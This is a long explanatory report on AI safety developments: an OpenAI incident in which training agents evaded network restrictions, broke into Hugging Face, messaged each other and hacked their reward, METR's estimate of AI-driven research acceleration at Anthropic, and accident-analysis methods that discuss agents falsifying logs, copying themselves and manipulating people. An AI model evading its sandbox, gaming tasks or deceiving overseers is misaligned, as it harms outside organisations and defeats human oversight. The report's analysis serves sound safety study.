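A further pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got around network restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents probing US government websites in the summer. If the Press Trust's account is right, an agent got around its restrictions even after two months of stronger controls.

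Those controls include stricter isolation and automated monitoring of models' written reasoning during training and testing. If the monitor raises a severe alarm, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

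That claim is plausible, but it concerns an incident that OpenAI had already studied in detail. Detection was also only part of the problem, since the run continued even though the alert on 27 June had worked. The 30-minute rule addresses that failure more directly, because staff no longer need to prove a run is dangerous before stopping it.

### Misconfiguration or capability?

A badly configured environment partly explains what happened. OpenAI had given many agents the same login to a shared service, which let them start leaving messages in May without exploiting any flaw. The test contained impossible tasks, and Hugging Face users had left valid credentials where anyone could find them. In *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks internet security threats, argues that the main lessons are old ones, such as isolating code and giving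 each account as little access as possible. It considers the attacker's speed and autonomy new, but the individual moves familiar.

These mistakes mattered so much because the agents were so capable. After OpenAI had repaired Artifactory, its agents found further flaws that nobody had known about within only a few days. They also found new flaws in Hugging Face's systems, which OpenAI had not configured. A less capable or less persistent model would probably have given up on the impossible tasks without exploiting the same openings.

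Training also contributed. In one exercise, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the page had no way to do this. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* coverage, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

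OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It also reports, as a preliminary result, that agents are over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test when they run with the instructions and software its customers get. This offers limited reassurance. A hundredfold reduction among 700 agents would still leave about seven, and it took only one to find the Hugging Face credentials. Companies will also keep testing models with some safeguards off to find out what the models can do.

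### Similar incidents elsewhere

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the evaluations were misconfigured, and a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Misconfiguration may therefore explain more of Anthropic's case than of OpenAI's, where the agents had to defeat existing barriers. Both companies were measuring their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and outsiders suffered some of the consequences.

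Other companies' agents have also communicated with each other. Wijk and colleagues note that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents with those agents, and refer to a report by AISI on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber tests. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has said incidents involving AISI and the security company Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack. Separate incidents make the behaviour harder to attribute to one company's package service.

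### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI decided which dates and questions Wijk and colleagues could investigate, and could remove confidential information from their report. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the first message boards in May and the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster. The researchers were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

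Within those limits, they had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including unedited reasoning. OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They also disclose that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

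A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested requiring it by law after serious incidents. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports a related concern among security specialists, that OpenAI's account leaves open which standards and controls the whole industry should adopt.

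METR wants investigations to go further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address the causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. For the Hugging Face attack, the public evidence on both questions still comes mainly from OpenAI.

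## Faster AI research at Anthropic through its own models

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. If a better model speeds up research, the company reaches its next improvement sooner, and that improvement may speed up research again. METR, whose researchers helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI had sped up research there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the increase.

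Anthropic gave its staff these models to speed up their work, so it intended at least some of this power. The size of the gain was harder to foresee. Anthropic's public estimate in August was lower than METR's in November, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi.

### What Anthropic measured itself

According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic claims that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges, and that the typical engineer merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

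Anthropic also asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is a large improvement on one task, but it saves little time overall if researchers spend most of their week on other work.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" while people supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though Anthropic notes that its own models made these ratings. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated the data and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Six months of ratings is little evidence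 for such a forecast. The index also doesn't measure speed, since Claude could lead a project that people would have finished just as quickly.

Anthropic estimated the overall effect in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before, because its models were starting to score too high on its most concrete tests for further improvement to show.

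### What METR could see

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews, received data on training, computing, headcount, code and spending on AI agents, and frequently met two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up. METR took no payment, but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

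METR saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones. Anthropic finished training what METR calls Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October. Someone who followed only public launches would have missed all three, although employees were already using unreleased models in their research.

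*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR worked from records and interviews. METR didn't try out these models itself and had not asked to. It could use the day most employees got access to each model to place released and unreleased models on one timeline.

### From test scores to a rate of progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers can score many models. No single benchmark can measure progress over several years, because early models fail nearly all of a hard one and later models solve nearly all of an easy one. Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI.

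Such an index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. In simplified form, the expected score is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

The number s sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A program looks for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores. Two models can then be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks.

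As an invented example, suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and s is 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 would score 50%, one at 160 would score 73%, one at 170 would score 88% and one at 180 would score 95%. Each 10-point increase in capability raises the score by less, from 23 percentage points at first to 7 at the end. The index corrects for this, so it can keep rising steadily while scores on individual benchmarks level off near 100%.

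A researcher can look for an acceleration by plotting each model's index against its date, then fitting one line to the models before a chosen month and another to those after it. The slope of each line is a rate of progress, and the acceleration is the later slope divided by the earlier one. If the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration would be 1.9.

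METR found this figure in its main analysis, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. (The 10 and 19 points are only an illustration.) NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

### How reliable is 1.9?

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on what METR assumes about how difficulty varies between tasks. With other assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

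A one-off jump can also look like a lasting increase in the rate of progress. If the index normally rises by 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds 9 more, that year's total is 19, but the next year's may be 10 again. Mythos Preview could have been such a model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that it may have used more compute than the trend would predict, in which case progress might slow again. The unreleased models, which came after Mythos Preview, made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump, and METR is confident that Anthropic had not begun to increase its training compute any faster.

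METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR suggests that this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. If the earlier figures were too low, 1.9 overstates the acceleration.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the opposite suspicion, that Anthropic may tune its models heavily for its internal benchmarks, so that they score better on its own index than on Epoch AI's. It mentions an attempt by the writer Ramez Naam to convert Mythos Preview's score to the public scale. If Anthropic had always tuned its models by the same amount, every score would be too high but the slope would be right. Tuning would inflate the acceleration only if it had increased since October 2025.

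The baseline is a more serious problem. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast. The AECI also focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Models may be improving less at open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, and METR doesn't know how far its result applies to such work.

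The figure of 1.9 may also be too low. Some growth rates had risen further in the latest data, and the AECI has sometimes understated how much the models' practical effects grew. Based on all this and on evidence the team could not publish, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, and some members of the team disagreed with it.

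### How much of the increase comes from AI?

Hiring, more computers and better ideas can also speed up progress, and Anthropic was growing quickly. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but one Anthropic researcher told it that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI assistance they now tried far more.

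METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. It guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps about 80%. It calls this substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had not reached a consensus.

The extra progress is 0.9 times the old rate. If AI causes 80% of it, AI adds 0.72 and the other causes add 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would then progress at about 1.18 times the old rate. AI would raise the pace from 1.18 to 1.9, making it about 1.6 times as fast, which is not quite a doubling. This calculation assumes that the effects of these causes can be added together, but in practice they interact, since a newly hired researcher also uses Claude.

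METR was told that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions still play a smaller part, although there are signs that this will soon change. This is compatible with the R&D Automation Index, on which Claude already led 26% of the work in August, because work that Claude leads under supervision still depends on people and may not be the most important work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

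### Twelve times faster at one's own work

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, they said on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, staff put little effort into their answers, and one person's improvement does not mean the whole company has sped up. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report as too small and badly framed, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but did not think the report had shown this.

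It also isn't obvious what "12 times as productive" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses Anthropic's earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would do just as well without any AI assistance if every employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings and when thinking. The author considered the literal claim very unlikely to be true. An employee who votes for 12 may instead be thinking of the tasks for which the model helps most.

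Even if the employees are right about those tasks, the company as a whole can speed up far less. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes the effect of speeding up only part of a job:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. For example, if AI made 52% of research 12 times faster and didn't affect the rest, a project that used to take 100 days would still need 48 days for the unaffected work, but only about 4 for the work that used to take 52. The whole project would take about 52 days, making it 1.9 times as fast.

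The 52% is the share needed to make the employees' figure fit METR's, not a measurement, so the example shows only that the two figures are compatible. Even if AI did the same 52% instantly, the slow part of the project would still take 48 days, limiting the overall speed-up to about 2.1 times.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR's full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted parts include METR's detailed reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could say where a redaction affected a finding. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

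McCandlish, who is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he explained that the redacted details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

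The roadmap argument is a reasonable case for keeping details from Anthropic's competitors. If a particular way of using agents has made research much faster, publishing it would help them do the same. But the argument doesn't justify withholding the details from a government body with a duty of confidentiality. thezvi suggests that the US Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in how the findings looked. It was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest such sale ever. News that a company is progressing twice as fast might please investors but alarm regulators, so it is hard to tell which way these interests would push Anthropic's choices. It did at least invite METR in and allow it to publish a conclusion that contradicted Anthropic's public statement.

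METR could see that contradiction because it had both the public and private versions of the August Risk Report. The public version put the speed-up below 2. The private version gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

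"Below 2" fairly summarised the central estimate, but a reader would probably have concluded that a doubling was still some way off. Anthropic's own analysts could not rule out that it had already happened. The public learned this in November, about three months later, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least one more model.

### The "dramatic acceleration" threshold

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The version that took effect in July 2026 defines a threshold of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out its two conditions:

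- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- This is plausibly attributable to AI automating AI R&D, and not to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

Anthropic said in its share sale documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

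Cotra's reading is reasonable, since METR's best judgement is that the pace of progress has doubled and the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause. But the case is not conclusive, because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compared the current pace with the average between March 2024 and October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered much. If that rate was, say, 20% higher than METR's baseline, a 1.9-fold acceleration would shrink to about 1.6-fold. Whether the threshold has been met therefore depends partly on whether Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow.

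It is also unclear whether AI must cause the whole doubling or only most of it. In the illustration above, AI alone speeds up progress by about 1.6 times. But the policy covers expected as well as observed speedups, so if Anthropic expects its next model to bring the speedup to 2 times, it has already met the first condition, whatever the current figure.

Other estimates from the same months are inconclusive. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7, according to thezvi. METR's 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks and say where it stands in relation to the policy. That analysis will be most useful if Anthropic specifies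 which earlier rate it uses for comparison.

### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

After a doubling, Anthropic's research might continue at the new pace without speeding up further, as a factory does after it buys better machines. The more alarming possibility is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors and each generation does so faster than the last.

Cotra argues that the doubling points to a very large change in research labour. Her reasoning has several steps:

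1. A model's capability depends on its algorithms and on the computing used to train it. If both used to contribute equally and computing keeps growing at the old rate, progress in algorithms must triple for total progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
2. Algorithmic research needs labour and computing for experiments. In a simple economic model that treats them as equally important, the pace depends on the square root of each. With no extra computing, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
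3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes ever more labour to keep up the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra estimates, Anthropic may need a labour speed-up of about 10.

She notes that this is close to the 12 that employees report. The agreement is interesting but should not count for much, because her figure is, as she says, very uncertain, and METR considers the polls very weak evidence.

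Cotra's model and Amdahl's law lead to very different forecasts. If researchers became another ten times faster, overall progress would hardly change under Amdahl's law with 52% of the work affected, because the other 48% would take as long as before. In Cotra's model, algorithmic research would go about three times as fast. The disagreement is about whether faster researchers can make up for scarce computing, for example by choosing better experiments or testing ideas on smaller models, or mostly have to wait for results.

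METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments. This supports Cotra's view more than the argument from Amdahl's law. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and is not confident in its current view. Outsiders cannot check the analysis because Anthropic redacted it.

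Whether the process keeps speeding up also depends on how quickly the problems get harder. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each new generation of models makes research 30% faster, but the next generation takes 20% more research to build. If the first generation took six months, the tenth after it would take less than three. If each generation instead takes 40% more research than the last, that same generation would take over a year. AI speeds up research by the same amount in both cases, so measuring only this speed-up would not show which case is real.

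Cotra says that superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation. It is useful as a warning of how fast things could move, but it assumes that the gains from better models will keep outrunning the growing difficulty of further progress. METR had thought that a large acceleration would be surprising, because of diminishing returns and because progress depends on computing. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. If METR's result is right, both underestimated the acceleration so far, but diminishing returns could still stop it from compounding.

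Evidence from OpenAI is mixed. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to complete. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

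In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His objection is a good reason not to infer faster research from impressive benchmark scores alone, but he wrote in September, before METR published the trend for Anthropic's unreleased models. thezvi argues that anyone looking only at public models could still have seen Mythos Preview as a single step up, with no change in pace since.

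To follow the question further, researchers will need better tests as well as more access. On 20 November, METR published a study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to its full title, these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". Anthropic has the same problem with its own saturated tests. Unless new tests keep up, a company's research could speed up again without the company finding out until it had trained several more models.

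## Accident analysis applied to organisations that use AI

Safety science is the study of how accidents happen and how to prevent them. Many of its researchers look for an accident's causes throughout the organisation, including its targets, staffing and communication, as well as in the part that broke or the person who made the last mistake. On this view, an AI agent can be dangerous even when it works as its makers intended, because the people around it may misunderstand what it can do.

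Engineers mostly use fault trees, the method behind TASRA, to analyse failures that begin with a broken component. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin instead with unsafe interactions and inadequate control.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that certain systems will have catastrophic accidents however carefully people run them, a view now known as normal accident theory. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) describes the two properties that these systems share. Interactive complexity means that the parts affect each other in ways that are hard to predict. Tight coupling means that the parts depend on each other so heavily that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Accidents in such systems are "normal" because they follow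 from the system's structure, even if they are rare. A thousand purchasing agents that share one demand forecast are tightly coupled, since a misplaced decimal point in the forecast reaches all of them at once.

Researchers on high-reliability organisations observed that aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and some nuclear power stations do dangerous work every day with very few serious accidents. They credit habits that an organisation can learn. Staff report small errors, study near misses and check each other's work, and in an emergency the person who knows most about the problem decides, whatever their rank. Supporters of normal accident theory doubt that good habits are enough when a system's design lets failures spread. AI may also make such habits harder to develop, because they take years of practice with familiar equipment, while a company may replace the model behind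 an agent every few months.

### The crash in Tempe

Macrae studied one accident to learn what makes AI systems fail in practice. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Macrae analysed 48 reports on the crash, including federal investigation documents, Uber's safety reviews and press articles.

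| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The software detected Herzberg, but kept changing its classification of her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". After each change it could no longer use the record of her movements. |
| 1.5 seconds before | It treated her as a stationary object in the car's lane and adjusted its course slightly. |
| 1.2 seconds before | It classified her as a bicycle and identified an emergency, but a built-in delay held back any response for one second. |
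| 0.2 seconds before | The delay ended and an alarm sounded. Uber had designed the software not to make an emergency stop when a crash was imminent. |
| 0.7 seconds after | The human operator braked. |

At 39 miles an hour, the car travelled about 17 metres during the one-second delay. Police calculated that Herzberg would have been clear of the car if she had had time to walk another 2.1 feet.

The operator had been looking away from the road for about a third of the drive while her phone streamed a television show. Macrae looks beyond her conduct to explain why so much depended on her. He sorts the reasons into five sources of risk and calls the framework SOTEC, after their initials.

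- **Structural** risks come from the way parts depend on each other. The wrong classifications prevented the software from predicting Herzberg's path, so the car did not avoid her early, and then the delay and the missing emergency stop left only the operator. Uber could also put new software on public roads with few checks, so a programming weakness could quickly become a danger to pedestrians.
- **Organisational** risks come from weak supervision, expertise and rules. Uber had no safety management system for its tests and no dedicated safety manager. Five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It did not monitor routinely whether the remaining operator was paying attention, and the car did not alert her when it detected a hazard and began the delay. Arizona imposed little oversight of its own.
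- **Technological** risks come from the equipment's abilities and limits. Uber had not designed the software to assume that a pedestrian outside a marked crossing might be crossing the road. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which would probably have prevented the fatal collision.
- **Epistemic** risks come from gaps in what people know. Operators regularly met pedestrians crossing away from marked crossings, yet the software remained poor at handling them. Near misses reportedly waited days for a review, and an experienced manager warned that the fleet was producing more incidents than staff could analyse.
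- **Cultural** risks come from shared values and habits. Uber's managers reportedly concentrated on the number of miles driven and feared that the company would not survive unless it got to market early. Staff had no authority to stop the tests if they thought the cars were unsafe, and the company assumed that one person could stay alert for hours.

These sources reinforced each other. The pursuit of mileage reportedly contributed to the removal of the second operator, and the wish to give passengers a smoother ride contributed to the one-second delay. Uber's organisational failures came partly from its fear of losing a race, although writers on catastrophic AI risk often list organisational failures and races between developers separately. An AI company in a similar position might spend too little on security to prevent the theft of a model, or mistake a more capable model for a safer one.

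Macrae calls the framework provisional because he derived its five sources from this single crash. Their good fit with the crash is therefore not an independent test. Other firms may have had many of the same weaknesses without killing anyone. The evidence on Uber's culture comes largely from press reports, although Macrae considers them well sourced.

Uber relied on its car to do more than it could, whereas the operators in a case of unexpected power underestimate their machine. Slow review of a machine's behaviour can cause both mistakes. A firm that needs days to review a near miss will probably also be slow to notice that its machine can do something new.

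### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT, developed a more general way to analyse such failures, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, an accident results from inadequate control, meaning that nobody enforced the limits that would have kept the system safe. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that this can happen even when every component in the control loop works properly.

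Analysts begin with a diagram of the control structure. A controller is a person, group or machine that keeps something else within limits. It does this through control actions, such as approving a request or cutting off access, and it needs feedback on whether they are working. Controllers form layers. A regulator may oversee a company, whose managers oversee the staff who oversee an AI agent.

*Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay on losing control of AI that takes its title from Leveson's book, lists four things a controller must be able to do: sense what is happening, understand it, decide what to do, and act. Each can fail separately. A company that monitors its agents through logs cannot properly see what they are doing if the logs are false. A regulator may have accurate reports but too few experts to understand them. A public that understands a danger may lack the economic or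 political means to act.

STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method for finding hazards in such a structure before an accident. *RL-STPA* (2026) divides it into five steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which hazards could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, with its control actions and feedback.
3. Identify the circumstances in which each control action would be unsafe.
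4. Work out why a controller might act unsafely in those circumstances.
5. Write requirements that would prevent it.

In the third step, analysts check every control action for four kinds of mistake. The controller may fail to take a needed action, or take one that creates a hazard. It may act too early, too late or in the wrong order. It may stop an action too soon or continue it for too long.

### An approval that came to cover too much

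Suppose an insurer uses an agent to correct errors in its customers' records, and a supervisor must approve each job. When staff tested the agent in January, it made about ten changes before it got stuck and asked for help. They therefore decided that one approval per job was enough. The supervisor approves 20 jobs a day, which allows about 200 changes. (All the figures are invented.)

In June the supplier replaces the model with one that rarely gets stuck. The supervisor approves a job to correct one postcode. The agent finds what looks like the same error in 2,000 other records and changes them all. Premiums depend on the postcode, so 2,000 customers get new prices, some of them wrong. Twenty such approvals a day would allow 40,000 changes.

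The supervisor has followed the rule, and her approval would have been harmless in January. But the rule worked only because the agent used to get stuck, and nobody had written that down. The agent's requests for help also gave her feedback on what it was doing, and they have almost stopped. She may misread this as a sign that everything is going well, when she actually knows less about the work of an agent that can now do more.

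An STPA analyst could find all four kinds of mistake here:

| Unsafe control action | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Nobody suspends the agent's permissions when the supplier replaces the model |
| Creates a hazard | The supervisor approves a job that can now affect thousands of records |
| Wrong time or order | Staff test the new model a month after it has started work |
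| Stops too soon or lasts too long | The approval for one postcode stays valid while the agent moves on to other records |

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a hazard of this type, in which the safeguards do not match the abilities or autonomy of the model in use. Its analysis requires the system to detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing safeguards can cover.

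The insurer could restrict the model by making every approval expire after ten changes. This would work whatever the agent could do, as long as it could not alter the limit. To detect the mismatch, the insurer would need to count the changes made under each approval and have the supplier announce every new model. The announcement would have to reach the supervisor as well as the department that pays the supplier.

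### When the agent can affect its controllers

An AI agent, unlike a valve, might try to get round its controls. *Engineering a Safer World* argues that a capable agent could act on any level of the structure above it, because somebody directs it to or because it pursues the wrong goal. It could falsify logs, copy itself to computers that its operators do not monitor, or influence the politicians who write the rules. This makes accident analysis partly a security problem. For example, the insurer's ten-change limit needs protection from an agent that could find a way to edit it.

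The essay describes loss of control as a process in which one breach makes the next easier, so there may be several chances to interrupt it. It therefore recommends following the control structure upwards from the agent, through managers and company boards, to courts, regulators and public debate. The higher levels are often slow. Leveson observed that safety standards can take years to develop or change, so they may lag behind the technology. In the example, the insurer's agent changed within five months. The essay also identifies ways AI could strengthen control, such as tools that trace which system did what.

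### A traffic manager that nobody has built

Analysts can also apply these ideas to a system that does not exist yet. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary AI called MILTON that manages the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. MILTON controls driverless cars, electronic signs and surveillance equipment, and a human team monitors it. Its goals are to make road transport safer, more efficient, less polluting and cheaper to run.

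The researchers mapped five main tasks, a total of 33 people, organisations and machines, and 41 kinds of information that pass between them. They then used a method called EAST Broken Links to consider, for each link on the map, what could go wrong if a piece of information failed to arrive. For instance, if MILTON never receives data on crashes, it cannot learn what is causing them.

They found 363 risks, 141 of them from broken links between tasks and 222 from broken links between MILTON and the people, organisations and machines around it. Some risks count under several headings:

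| What is at risk | Links between tasks | Links with people, organisations and machines |
|---|---|---|
| Road safety | 65 | 118 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 |
| Human control of MILTON | 11 | 10 |
| The environment | 7 | 14 |
| The cost of the road system | 6 | 12 |

The remaining categories were design (26 risks), compliance (11) and MILTON's self-preservation (three). In one of the risks to human control, MILTON does not receive its objectives and may choose its own. In another, MILTON does not pass its plans to its controllers, who then cannot check them.

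McLean and colleagues also noticed that MILTON would have to reach cyclists and pedestrians mainly through apps and the media. They suggest it might use these channels to manipulate people, for example by campaigning to get human drivers off the roads, or might press insurers to raise those drivers' premiums. Nobody would have intended to give traffic software such power over people. The researchers found this risk by studying who was connected to whom. They could not have found it by breaking links alone, because it does not require any information to go missing.

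A more detailed map would have produced more links to break, so the total of 363 does not measure danger. One researcher broke the links and the rest of the team reviewed the results, but no outside experts checked them. The team also left out the risks of connecting MILTON to the internet and any links that did not involve it. The study is most useful as a source of specific questions for a transport department to ask before buying such a system.

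### Thousands of risks at work

La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, used a language model to look for risks on a much larger scale. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks from a US government database of occupations and asked GPT-4o-mini for up to five ways an AI agent could cause harm in each. They told the model to consider the agent's abilities, its interaction with people, and wider effects on organisations and society. They added 222 real incidents and 11 failures from another study to the resulting 8,356 scenarios, and sorted all 8,589 into 15 categories.

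To check the generated scenarios, 45 workers each rated ten from their own occupation. Workers in the same occupation rated the same ten, so the 450 ratings covered only about 100 scenarios, roughly 1% of the collection. The workers gave them an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated all the generated scenarios and gave them an average of 4.81. The workers' ratings are better evidence, because two language models may make the same mistakes about what is plausible.

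The largest category, with 31% of the generated scenarios, was agents making errors, such as misreading a situation. The second largest, with 21%, was the erosion of workers' abilities. In most of these scenarios, people had stopped questioning or checking the agent's work, and nearly all involved an agent that assists a worker instead of replacing one. This is a reason not to assume that a human supervisor makes a system safe. In the insurer's case, a supervisor who had stopped reading the agent's work would not notice the change in June even if the evidence were on her screen.

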